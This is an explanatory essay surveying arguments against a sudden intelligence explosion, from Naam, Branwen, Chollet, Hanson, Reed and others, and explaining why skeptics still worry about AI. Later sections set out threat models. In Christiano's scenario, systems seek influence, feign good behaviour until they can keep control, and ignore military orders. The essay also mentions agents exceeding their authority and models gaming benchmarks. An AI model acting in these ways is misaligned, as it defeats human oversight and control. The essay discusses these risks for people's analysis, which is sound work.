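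The arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions are inconsistent. By the same rule, the team's 1 unit of effort could have produced only a level 1 mind. To reach level 2, the team must have supplied 4 units, perhaps by working four times as long. If the AI gets the same amount of time, its doubled ability gives it 8 units, enough to design a successor of level √8, or about 2.83, which is 41 percent better than the AI itself.

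Naam's second post, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, removes this inconsistency. It defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research and assumes that a designer of level 1 can create an AI of level 2. A reader, Paul Baumbart, used a spreadsheet to test different assumptions about difficulty. If difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, each generation is twice as intelligent as the last. Naam reported that with almost any steeper rise, the gains shrink and no runaway occurs. If difficulty rises with the square of intelligence, each new level is twice the square root of the one before, so the AIs approach level 4 and never pass it.

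This is a better argument than the 70 percent figure, but it still rests on an analogy, since we can't infer how hard it is to design minds from how hard it is to simulate molecules. It also assumes fixed resources, as Naam partly acknowledged when he said the curves left out new hardware.

### Branwen's reply

The writer known as Gwern Branwen attacked both posts in a long essay, *Complexity no Bar to AI*. One of its objections to the 70 percent figure is that an AI asked to design a successor could copy itself with almost no effort, and the copy would be 100 percent as intelligent as the original. No sensible designer would replace a working design with a worse one.

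The same point applies to the second post. In practice developers improve on what they have, so they should only have to do the work of getting from the old level to the new one. Branwen also objected to holding the computing power fixed. If each gain requires more computation than the last, a capable system or its owners can buy more chips or let the process run longer.

The table shows the effects of these changes. In every case, the human team is at level 1 and designs a first AI at level 2. Where designs build on one another, the team starts from a level 1 design. Where hardware grows, it doubles after each generation, and doubling the hardware doubles the design effort.

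| Assumption | First four generations | Later generations |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty rises in proportion to N, fresh start each time | 2, 4, 8, 16 | Keep doubling |
| Difficulty rises as N to the power 1.1, fresh start each time | 2, 3.8, 6.7, 11.2 | Level off at about 2,000 |
| Difficulty rises as N², fresh start each time | 2, 2.8, 3.4, 3.7 | Level off at 4 |
| Difficulty rises as N², each design builds on the last | 2, 3.2, 4.4, 5.7 | Keep rising, by up to 1.5 per generation |
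| Difficulty rises as N², fresh start, hardware doubles each generation | 2, 4, 8, 16 | Keep doubling |

The result depends heavily on the exponent. At 1.1 there is technically no runaway, because growth eventually stops, but it stops at about 2,000 times the ability of the people who started it. Building on earlier designs removes that ceiling, even with squared difficulty, although each gain is a smaller percentage than the last. Doubling the hardware each generation makes intelligence double again, but only because somebody keeps supplying the hardware. If each generation takes two years because a new data centre takes that long to build, intelligence doubles every two years and the doubling doesn't speed up.

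Branwen also objected more broadly to arguments from computational complexity, the theory of how quickly the work grows as a problem gets larger. Many of its discouraging results concern exact answers in the worst case, which people rarely need. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard example of a problem that becomes intractable as it grows. Yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 percent of the best possible length. Protein folding, one of Naam's examples, turned out similarly. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the shapes of many proteins from known examples, without simulating every atom.

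Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, had made much the same argument as Naam. He argued that some mathematical problems will always be difficult for computers, so people who push back the boundary of such problems will never run out of work. Branwen pointed out that chess and Go are hard in this sense, and machines beat the best humans at both. The limits that complexity theory describes apply to people as well as machines, so they can't show that machines will do no better than people.

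Branwen again used chess to show that small advantages can have large effects. By their ratings, the leading chess program of 2016 would score about 94 percent against Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history, at his peak. With that edge, it would win a five-game match about 99.8 percent of the time. Evolution offers a looser comparison. A human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and although Branwen suspects that each added neuron brought less than the one before, humans took over the planet.

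These examples are fairly convincing evidence that a machine moderately better than people could matter a great deal, especially in direct competition. They don't show that such a machine would arrive suddenly or quickly build something better still. Branwen dismisses "escape velocity" as a straw man, because neither Good nor Vinge said that intelligence had to grow without limit. That is fair, but Good did predict an explosion, and a slow climb to somewhat above human level wouldn't be one.

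### When self-improvement accelerates

Naam and Branwen can both be right about a good deal, because which conclusion holds depends on how steeply difficulty rises with ability and on the supply of resources. In the realistic case where designs build on one another, and with hardware fixed, ability grows by a constant percentage if difficulty rises exactly in proportion to it. If difficulty rises more steeply, that percentage falls over time, and it increases only if difficulty rises less steeply.

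Economists usually express this as returns to research, or r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Naam's squared difficulty corresponds to an r of one half, since doubling ability takes four times the effort. Progress from software alone accelerates only if r is above 1. Neither Naam nor his critics had a measurement of r in 2014. Researchers have since tried to estimate it, and Naam published a new estimate in 2026.

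His calculation therefore doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, but it shows the gap in Good's argument, since progress can slow even if each machine designs a better one. Programmers have used computers to write better software since the first compilers, which translate code that people can read into instructions a machine can run. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar point about tools in general in a 2008 post, which opens his collected debate with Yudkowsky. Tools often help to improve other tools, which in time help to improve the first, and Hanson treats such cycles as part of ordinary growth. Automated AI research would exceed ordinary growth only if its returns were unusually high or if the supply of chips and experiments grew along with the machines' ability.

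## The objection that intelligence alone is not enough

Naam and Branwen both treated ability as something a designer has by itself. Other doubters think people get most of their abilities from practice, tools, schooling and one another, and expect the same to be true of machines. If they are right, a machine's abilities can't surge inside a single data centre, however good it becomes at rewriting its own software.

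### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, creator of the popular neural network library Keras, made this case in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet began by denying that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He argued that every known intelligent system is specialised. A human brain in an octopus's body, for example, might not survive more than a few days, because it has built-in expectations about hands, a mouth and movable eyes.

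Yudkowsky replied that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds with no regularities, and we don't live in one. His example is Laplace's rule for predicting a coin whose bias is unknown. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the chance of another head at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). That gives one half before the first flip, five sixths after four heads in a row, and about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. A rule that always gives 73 percent will do better if the coin's bias is 73 percent, but Laplace's rule nearly catches up within a couple of hundred flips, and it can also learn a bias of 7 percent. A person is more general still. If heads comes up on every third flip, Laplace's rule settles on one third, while a person sees the pattern and predicts each flip. So one method can be more general than another without being good at everything, and the theorem doesn't rule out a machine more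 general than people.

Chollet's argument that intelligence depends on surroundings is harder to dismiss. Children who grow up in the wild never properly acquire language. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken a single language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Chollet thought improving a brain without improving its surroundings was like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole line to produce more. He added that if brainpower mattered most, one might expect people with extremely high IQs to take over the world, but they don't.

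Yudkowsky agreed that a mind needs some experience, but denied that it must need a lot. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in three days by playing against itself, and became far better than any human. No person, however brilliant, could have worked out the game alone and then beaten the masters. He also thought we can infer little about what is possible from the differences between people, since all human brains have nearly the same design. The inability of even the smartest chimpanzee to build a rocket was no reason to conclude that humans couldn't.

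AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can sometimes do without centuries of human culture, but Go is unusually easy to learn alone. Its rules are short, a computer can reproduce them perfectly, and every game ends with an undisputed winner. The program therefore had its whole environment inside the machine, unlike a medical researcher or a company director.

Chollet's other main claim was that civilization designs AI, not any individual, because building one takes billions of brains and the books and machines they have accumulated. He concluded that a future AI could no more build something greater than itself than a single person can. Yudkowsky answered with a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who had coordinated their moves online under the guidance of four strong players. Many minds do often combine badly, partly because speech is a slow way to share thoughts, but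 Kasparov had learned from generations of earlier players, so he wasn't an isolated brain either. Bostrom's point about copying is a better reply to Chollet, since an AI running as many copies wouldn't have to work like one person. It could also start with most of what people have written.

Finally, Chollet pointed out, much as Hanson had, that self-improving systems are common. Empires, for example, use their conquests to conquer more, but eventually some other part of the system holds them back. Science also improves its own tools, but he thought physics had advanced no further between 1950 and 2000 than in the half-century before. He claimed that no complex system in the real world grows exponentially. Yudkowsky refuted this by citing world economic output, although steady growth of a few percent a year is not an explosion.

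Yudkowsky broadly accepted Chollet's description of recent science. He blamed bureaucracy and the need for every new scientist to learn everything from scratch. He also guessed that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, and they had computers but could run no new physical experiments, progress might be only 50 times faster. So even he expected bottlenecks to absorb most of the gain, and the two men disagree about how much would be left. Chollet's arguments are reasons to expect a slower process, but they don't show that an explosion is impossible. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) reached a similar conclusion in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agreeing with parts of Chollet's essay but not with its title.

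### Chollet's later view

Two years later Chollet gave a definition of intelligence that allows for degrees of generality. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines it as how efficiently a system acquires skill across a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far it had to generalise. If two systems begin with the same knowledge and get the same practice on tasks they didn't know in advance, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. By this definition AlphaGo Zero, which played millions of games against itself, was extremely skilled but not necessarily very intelligent.

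Chollet has since applied the distinction to language models. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his view that making models larger had reached its limits, and that enthusiasm for size had obscured the difference between memorised skill and real intelligence. He expected the field to move toward systems that adapt to new problems. Someone can accept this criticism of scaling and still expect another method to work.

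In March 2026 Chollet went further, calling intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" in posts that the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion. He wrote that improving intelligence is less like making a tower taller than like making a ball rounder, because at some point the ball is already nearly round. This follows from his definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a mind turns experience into skill. That efficiency must have a maximum, since any given experience contains only so much information. He thinks smart people are close to the bound but not at it. Machines would also be faster and have perfect memories, but he thinks people can mostly get these advantages from their tools.

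Smith had suggested something similar a year earlier. The mathematician Terence Tao may seem superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but he would sound like a fairly smart ordinary person when discussing where to have lunch, and perhaps nobody can do much better. Chaos may be one reason, because tiny measurement errors in a chaotic system grow until they ruin the forecast. If an error doubles every day, even a cleverer forecaster needs measurements about a thousand times more precise to predict ten days further ahead.

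But nobody has measured how close people are to the bound. Even if they are close, the bound limits how capable each mind can be, not how many minds there are or how fast they run. Smith himself points out that a country can't easily raise its birth rate but can build data centres and run more AIs. Many minds only slightly better than ours could therefore change the world a great deal, which is compatible with the position Chollet took in 2026.

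### Kelly on "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, who helped found the magazine *Wired*, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that thinking alone can solve problems that require experiments. In the interview *Kevin Kelly*, he also blames thinkism for people's habit of seeing the future only through a rear-view mirror. In a 2008 essay, he mainly criticized the hope that a superintelligence would quickly cure diseases and old age. He argued that even a superintelligence couldn't work out how the human body functions just by reading the existing literature. Somebody would have to run experiments on cells, animals and people, he said, and these would be slow because living things take time to respond.

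AlphaFold could predict protein shapes without new experiments because it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. No comparable collection of measurements exists for most questions about ageing.

A more intelligent experimenter might also need fewer experiments. Suppose human scientists would find a treatment on their tenth attempt, and each attempt takes a three-year trial that has to wait for the results of the last. They would need 30 years. A superintelligence that needed only two attempts would take six years. That would be a large improvement, but however fast the machine could think between trials, it couldn't find the treatment in a week.

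Yudkowsky thinks a machine might escape this dependence. In his reply to Chollet, he argued that if it could design proteins to order, it could build its own molecular machinery and would no longer need most of what the human economy produces. He doesn't estimate how many failed designs it would have to make and test first, which Kelly would ask. Kelly's objection is weaker when applied to AI research, since AI developers run most of their experiments on computers.

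Kelly also published a post arguing that no point on a smooth exponential curve is special. A reader objected that the singularity had always been about a moment when the rules change, not about the rate of change. In a reply that appears to be his, Kelly agreed, admitted that he had conflated the singularity with the intelligence explosion, and said that an abrupt change of that kind could come "any day now".

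### Hanson's fast but shared growth

Robin Hanson accepts much more of the singularity story than Chollet or Kelly. He estimates that the human economy has doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, about every thousand years under farming, and about every fifteen years under industry. The first change made growth roughly 250 times faster, and the second roughly 67 times faster. If machines that can replace human workers brought another jump of similar size, the economy would double every three to twelve weeks.

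Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about where such growth would happen, mostly in blog posts in November and December 2008. Yudkowsky thought one AI could leave everyone else behind. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2013) describes this happening perhaps within weeks or even hours. According to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the two debated again in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and Hanson wrote another post in 2014.

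Hanson based his objection on how economies normally grow. Most progress consists of a great many small improvements, made by different people in different places. Firms buy these from one another, copy them or hire away the people who understand them. A project that tried to invent everything itself would have to outpace the rest of the world combined, including rivals that traded with one another. He also thought a mind's capability depends more on how much it knows than on a few brilliant insights into its design. Yudkowsky's best counterexample was the human brain, whose fairly modest differences from a chimpanzee's had enormous consequences.

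Language models have turned out somewhat closer to Hanson's picture. They absorb a huge amount of knowledge that other people wrote down, and several companies have built comparable models using broadly similar methods. But only a few companies can afford to train the best models, so development is much less spread out than ordinary economic growth. Hanson's argument also weakens if AI firms stop publishing and selling their best systems, because it relies on trade and copying to keep rivals close together.

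An economist writing for Econlib agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places. But he was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all, and he thought observation a better guide to the world than imagination. His hesitation is understandable, since an economy that doubled every month would be 4,096 times larger after a year. Hanson rejects the idea that a single project would take over, but the future he expects would still be extremely disruptive for anyone who works for a living.

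### Where the problems would come from

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy group GovAI, bases an argument about today's systems on the need for experience. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) grants that companies may automate AI research, but denies that this would quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. He argues that a system can't become good at solving problems without a supply of those problems, and that for most work the only source is slow and expensive contact with the real world.

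Reed starts from how uneven AI's abilities are. A model may beat Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still be far from able to work as a lawyer. He thinks models become good at whatever developers give them a chance to practise. Developers now provide much of this practice through hand-built training environments, where a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. According to Mechanize, a company that makes these environments, one engineer spends about a week on an environment designed to fix a single failure.

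Software is the easy case, because the internet contains a huge amount of code. For most other work, it contains descriptions and advice but no record of someone doing the job step by step. Reed compares learning from this material to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A more efficient learning algorithm wouldn't help much, because the necessary data doesn't exist.

Reed gives two reasons why simulation won't fill the gap. First, an isolated AI couldn't tell whether it was really improving. He cites SWE-bench, a test in which models repair faults in real software projects. The projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accept. An AI that kept improving its score could get better at passing tests without improving as much at the work itself. His title refers to this problem through Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops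 being a good one once people make it their target.

His other reason resembles an argument that the economist Friedrich Hayek made about markets. What customers want and what they will pay become known only when they make choices. The AI company can't learn this in advance, because the information doesn't exist until somebody offers the product. Reed has had a similar experience with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours to play. He spends weeks preparing a strategy that turns out to be useless about five minutes into the game.

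Transformer reports a stronger version of the argument, in which the shortage of data slows even the automation of AI research. Reed told the magazine that running huge computing clusters, choosing experiments and making chips all depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that even if every employee of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, developers would need months of recordings to begin, and their first attempt to use them would fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for leading AI developers, said he can hire only so many top experts to design the tasks, and that anyone who tries to go much faster will "just produce slop".

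People who expect fast progress reply that developers can manufacture much of the data. A model can write many mathematics problems, attempt them, and keep only the answers that pass a check. Developers then train the next model on those answers. Simulated environments let a model practise far more often than it could in reality. AlphaZero, a program related to AlphaGo Zero, mastered chess this way in four hours. Companies are also buying more data. Davidson told the magazine Transformer that "the market economy will find a way", and the magazine puts companies' spending on outside data at billions of dollars a year.

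This works when checking an answer is easier than finding it, as in mathematics and much of programming. It is far less convincing for negotiating a peace deal or managing a large company, where nobody knows how to write a program that checks the result. The reply therefore supports the idea of automated AI research better than it supports the claim that every other ability would follow within months. Reed could still cite Patel as an ally in May, before Patel changed his mind.

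Reed's argument also has a weakness, because AI is not isolated from the world now. Companies already sell their models to very large numbers of people, who use them on real problems every day. Many copies of a model can also gain experience at the same time. If a thousand firms each used one copy for a week, and the developer could combine what the copies learned, the system would gain about 19 years of experience. Reed answers that people couldn't develop a good method of learning on the job without varied, real problems to test it on. This is plausible, but Reed doesn't say how many problems they would need. Running more copies also can't speed up some results. It takes five years to see whether a five-year business plan worked, even if ten thousand copies are each trying one.

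Reed warns readers that his claims are bombastic, and calls one of the main ones partly a guess. He doesn't rule out superintelligence or expect the world to look normal in 50 years. He predicts that AI companies will have to win one industry after another, and that organisations with good records of real work will have more bargaining power than they realise.

### Invention, application and diffusion

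The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion about the pace of change by looking at how people adopt technology. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they also consider normal technologies even though both transformed society. They distinguish three processes that people often treat as one. Researchers invent new methods, companies turn those methods into products for particular jobs, and then firms, governments and households change how they work to use those products. This last process, diffusion, is usually the slowest.

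Electricity is the standard example. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects on society to take decades for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous and institutions have to test a system before they trust it. They also base their preference for policies that make society more resilient on this expectation.

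They also doubt that AI will outclass people in many areas that matter. In a passage that Smith quotes, they say that much real-world error is "irreducible" because events are partly random, and that people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, especially if those people work in teams with simple tools. Forecasting contests can test this prediction, which makes it more useful than most claims about the limits of intelligence.

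The figures on adoption partly support them. A survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 40 percent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. That is very fast, but they estimated that people used it in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. By the time Smith wrote two years later, AI had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics. He wrote that most people use AI every day, yet he found no significant disruption of employment and described productivity growth as decent but not amazing.

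So people started using AI quickly while its effect on the economy stayed modest, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. This is only weak evidence for their claim that AI will take decades to transform the economy, since someone who expected a sudden takeoff in 2027 would also have predicted a fairly ordinary 2026. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Smith quotes, blames the modest effect on governance and other frictions, which institutions could eventually reduce. If the cause is instead a limit on what intelligence can do, removing those frictions would change much less.

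Slow diffusion also doesn't prevent fast progress inside an AI company. The company already owns the chips, its staff are eager to try new tools, and it doesn't have to wait for a hospital or ministry to change its procedures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff wrote all the code themselves in its first years, then used chatbots for short pieces, and from 2025 had AI agents that could write and edit whole files. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, METR guessed in the report that moved Lifland and colleagues' forecasts that about 80 percent of the company's recent acceleration was due to AI.

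An AI company could therefore automate most of its own research while many other firms were still deciding whether to buy its product. In Reed's view, the resulting system would be excellent at AI research but much weaker at jobs it had never practised. If Davidson is right, it could soon learn those jobs too. People outside the company would then have little warning, because they would have judged AI's progress by the slow changes in their own workplaces.

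## Why people who reject the singularity still worry about AI

Much of the harm people fear from AI depends on what it can do and how heavily people rely on it, whether it took two years or thirty to reach that point. In 2009, a group of prominent AI researchers who doubted there would be an intelligence explosion held a cautious version of this view.

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), had convened the group the year before to discuss the long-term future of the field. Its 25 members included Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Margaret Boden, according to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*. After several months of discussion by email and phone, they met at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. The biologists had faced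 an urgent problem, whereas AI researchers in 2009 called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

The interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) describes the panel as skeptical about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. Panelists thought futurists and novelists focused on utopia or catastrophe and overlooked more ordinary problems. They suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were.

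Yet the panelists also wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, so that fewer would behave unexpectedly. They worried that criminals or hostile governments would use AI, for example in malware that learns, or in programs that study a person for a long time and then secretly act against them. They knew of no such attack at the time, but recommended working on defences before one came. They wanted systems that could explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties and hand control back to people smoothly. They also discussed who should be liable when an autonomous system does costly, unforeseen damage. Some panelists even wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and work out what forms it could take.

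People can doubt the singularity and still worry about AI, since a medical system that behaves unpredictably can kill patients even if it never improves itself. The panel's doubt that people will lose control of AI is harder to assess, because the interim report contains almost no argument for it. An intelligence explosion is only one way people might lose control, so doubting it doesn't settle whether they could.

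About five years after the panel, Selman recalled in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that its members had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside their field alarmist. By then, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear after more than 50 years of work. Few had predicted this, and many had given up on neural networks, the method that made it possible. The panel's research proposals have therefore held up better than its estimate of what was likely.

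### A choice between dangers

The computer scientist Devdatt Dubhashi and the computational linguist Shalom Lappin rejected the singularity more bluntly in 2017. Like Allen and Greaves, they argued that hardware trends don't predict progress in AI, which comes in irregular spurts. AI systems at the time performed narrow tasks, learned mostly from examples people had labelled, and did not improve themselves.

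Dubhashi and Lappin also discussed a well-known thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. If it became superintelligent, it might use every resource it could reach, including people, to make more paper clips. They thought this showed only that such a disaster was logically possible. Scientists understand climate change and gene editing well enough to estimate the dangers, but nobody could do the same for superintelligence. They considered the chance of a singularity extremely small, at least in the foreseeable future.

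They were much more worried about jobs. They cited reports that automation could eliminate up to half of all jobs in countries such as the United States and Sweden over the next few decades, including those of accountants and medical and legal consultants. They expected the people who design and own the machines to become richer and most others to become poorer. They hoped that people would work alongside AI, but didn't think this would be enough, and saw no plausible government plan for the upheaval.

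Their technical objections are now out of date, since language models learn mostly from unlabelled text and can do many kinds of work. They also judged the danger they dismissed by a stricter standard than job losses, which nobody had a well-tested way to forecast either. Nine years later Smith still found no significant disruption of employment, though "the next few decades" had not yet passed.

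### Misuse and dependence

AI can help people do harm long before it can design its own successor. The philosopher David Thorstad, an academic critic of the singularity, has pointed to misinformation, deepfakes and election interference as more immediate concerns, according to ExpertFile's *Arguments against the singularity* (2024).

Smith calls himself agnostic about the explosion, but in his 2026 introduction to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, he sees a substantial chance that AI will kill most people on Earth within a decade or two by designing "superviruses". He says AI can already design viruses not found in nature. He thinks it may be a secondary question whether a nihilistic individual, a doomsday cult or a rogue AI releases a supervirus.

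Kelly's objection to thinkism applies to this fear too. Somebody has to make the virus and test whether it spreads, which takes a laboratory, skill and time, and Smith doesn't estimate how much of that work AI could do. But an attacker has an advantage over someone developing a medicine, because one success among many attempts is enough. If each attempt had a one in 10,000 chance of working, 10,000 independent attempts would give a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster. The danger therefore depends heavily on how many people have access to a capable system, and that number can grow even if the system stops improving.

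The novelist William Hertling worries more about accidents. He doubts a hard takeoff partly because testing takes so long. If the first human-level AI needed 10,000 computers to run, and each of 1,000 possible improvements took 12 hours to train and test, one round would take 500 days without spare computers for parallel tests.

Hertling thinks that an AI no smarter than a person could still affect far more than a person can. A bad doctor may harm a few dozen patients, while a faulty medical AI in every hospital could harm hundreds of thousands. He asks what would happen if a fault shut down home heating in winter, or stopped the pumps that bring water to a city. If a fault stopped delivery vehicles that had no manual controls, people in cities might run out of food in about three days. Programmers already don't understand much of their own code, he says, and AI systems are often harder to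 understand. AI agents exceeded their authority in several incidents in 2026, none of which required an intelligence explosion.

These dangers grow as people hand over more infrastructure to AI and remove the manual alternatives. Slow adoption would delay this, but over that time people would also forget how to manage without AI.

### Work, wealth and bargaining power

People who lose their jobs lose bargaining power as well as income, because a strike puts pressure on an employer only if the employer needs the strikers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this point from firms to whole societies.

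For over a century, about 60 percent of US economic output has gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues infer that the economy serves people largely because it runs on their work and spending. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas earn a living supplying it, and because the customer also earns a wage. If machines do the work more cheaply, money will by default stop flowing mainly to workers. Firms that insist on employing people will lose business to firms that don't. People will also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which will make them even easier to replace.

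Governments might also lose some of their reasons to look after citizens. A state funded by taxes on AI profits wouldn't depend on its people's earnings, so it would have less need to represent them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even very cruel governments have relied on human labour, and that this reliance left people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. Automation could remove this limit on governments by replacing human labour.

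Thorstad accepts a milder version of the worry about concentrated power. He thinks that in a true singularity, the benefits of growth would go to a few technology companies that could soon control most of the world economy, unless governments or others intervened. He considers the problem less urgent if growth is slower, but thinks proposals to make companies share exceptional profits would still be important. Dubhashi and Lappin, who expected no singularity, feared a similar division between owners and everyone else.

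### Losing control gradually

Skeptics can also fear losing control of AI. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity calls the debate about recursive self-improvement unfocused and oversimplified. But the employee thinks letting AI direct the development of its successors with little practical human oversight would be a bad idea, and would support laws around the world to prevent it.

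Two of the best-known accounts of how people could gradually lose control come from writers who may not doubt the singularity. Christiano wrote one in 2019, years before Mother Jones quoted him as one of the alarmed voices in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Kulveit and colleagues wrote the other. They argue that humanity could lose its influence without an intelligence explosion, not that an explosion is unlikely.

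Christiano's *What failure looks like* begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and those that aren't. A machine can learn by trial and error to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because it can check whether he did, but it can't learn that way to help him decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants. Similarly, a police force can reduce reported crime either by preventing crime or by discouraging complaints, and the figures look the same in both cases.

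Institutions already pursue such numbers, and machine learning makes them much better at it. Companies might increase profits by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors would own more wealth on paper, but advisers who manipulate them would make the real decisions. People would notice problems and correct the measures for a while, until the system became too complicated for them to reason about. Many might sense that something was wrong, but they would also be getting richer. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper", and thinks there may be no single moment when people agree that things have gone wrong.

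The second half of the essay describes a more sudden failure. Training tries out a huge number of behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence would also score well, because doing so would lead developers to give it more to do. Christiano says he doesn't know how often this would happen. It is more likely because many goals would lead a system to seek influence. But developers change their systems gradually, and they might reach one that does roughly the right thing before any is sophisticated enough to deceive them.

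If such systems became common, they would behave well for as long as good behaviour brought them more influence. Once people could no longer manage without automated systems, a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack might disrupt many of them at once. Systems that had cooperated would then gain more by keeping control. Christiano also describes a version without visible destruction, in which military leaders give an order and their automated forces ignore it.

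He thought both problems would be worse if progress were fast, but wrote that he was "scared even if we have several years". A very fast takeoff would mostly change where the failures happen, since they could occur inside one AI laboratory before its systems spread through the economy. He returned to the gradual version in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety. He described a scenario in which people have delegated nearly all their work to 100 billion AI workers. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the workers could stop them from reversing the decision.

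Christiano bases his argument mainly on what machines learn to pursue, while Kulveit and colleagues base theirs on what firms, states and cultures reward. They think people could lose their influence even if every AI system did what its owner intended. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people are well off but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can't afford land, energy or food because machines can use them more profitably.

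Relative disempowerment can happen without any acceleration. Suppose wages make up 60 percent of an economy and grow by 2 percent a year, while the whole economy grows by 10 percent. After twenty years, workers would earn about 49 percent more than before, but their share of the economy would have fallen to 13 percent. Few people living through those years would consider them a catastrophe. It is harder to argue that relative disempowerment would become absolute, because owners of capital might share their gains, or governments might tax them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

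In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that such scenarios are too one-sided because their feedback always makes matters worse, as if people would watch their decline without organising against it. He expects political movements, different paths in different countries and possibly serious conflict. He suggests that the expectation of a technological singularity could alone cause a sudden break in society, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail.

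Both accounts consider resistance. Christiano expected popular campaigns for reform and thought most would be badly directed, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss attempts to protect human work by law. But neither gives much reason to think resistance would usually fail, so Jedlička is right that the outcome is less certain than they suggest. His argument is only partly reassuring, because large conflicts over AI could themselves do great damage.

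### How much depends on speed

Thorstad thinks doubting an intelligence explosion should make people less worried about extinction. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but in *Against the singularity hypothesis* he denies that anyone has shown it would then grow explosively. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to increase a thousandfold. In a model by Bostrom that Thorstad criticises, the same increase takes less than eighteen months.

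Thorstad then examines the best-known argument that AI could cause human extinction, which he attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Its first premise is that an intelligence explosion gives one AI a large enough lead to dominate the world. Its other premises are that a very intelligent machine could have almost any final goal, and that many different goals would lead it to seek power and resources. He argues that without the explosion, people who predict an existential catastrophe have to explain three further things.

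People who reject the singularity but still worry about AI must explain how one system would gain control when rivals and governments had time to respond. They must also show that a machine less powerful than a singularity would produce could still destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. That would take far more than hacking or financial crime. Thorstad notes growing agreement that even using every existing nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably not come close. And if the danger is distant, they must explain why people should act now. Later generations may be richer and better informed, and safety methods designed for present systems may be useless for future ones, just as methods designed for the rule-based programs of earlier decades would be useless for neural networks.

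The first point is a good reply to the fear of a sudden takeover by a single machine, but it is much weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, because in their account no system has to seize anything. The second applies to them too, since they say only that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction". The third works only if slow progress also means distant danger. But human-level AI could arrive soon and improve slowly afterwards, which would leave little reason to postpone the work.

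There is also a middle case, in which the economy grows more than tenfold in a decade, or more than about 26 percent a year. A commenter on Harris's summary of the paper proposed calling this a "singularity." Such growth would transform the world, though people might still be firmly in control. In a reply, someone who appears to be Thorstad says that the paper isn't about an economic singularity, so its doubts about extinction leave this possibility open.

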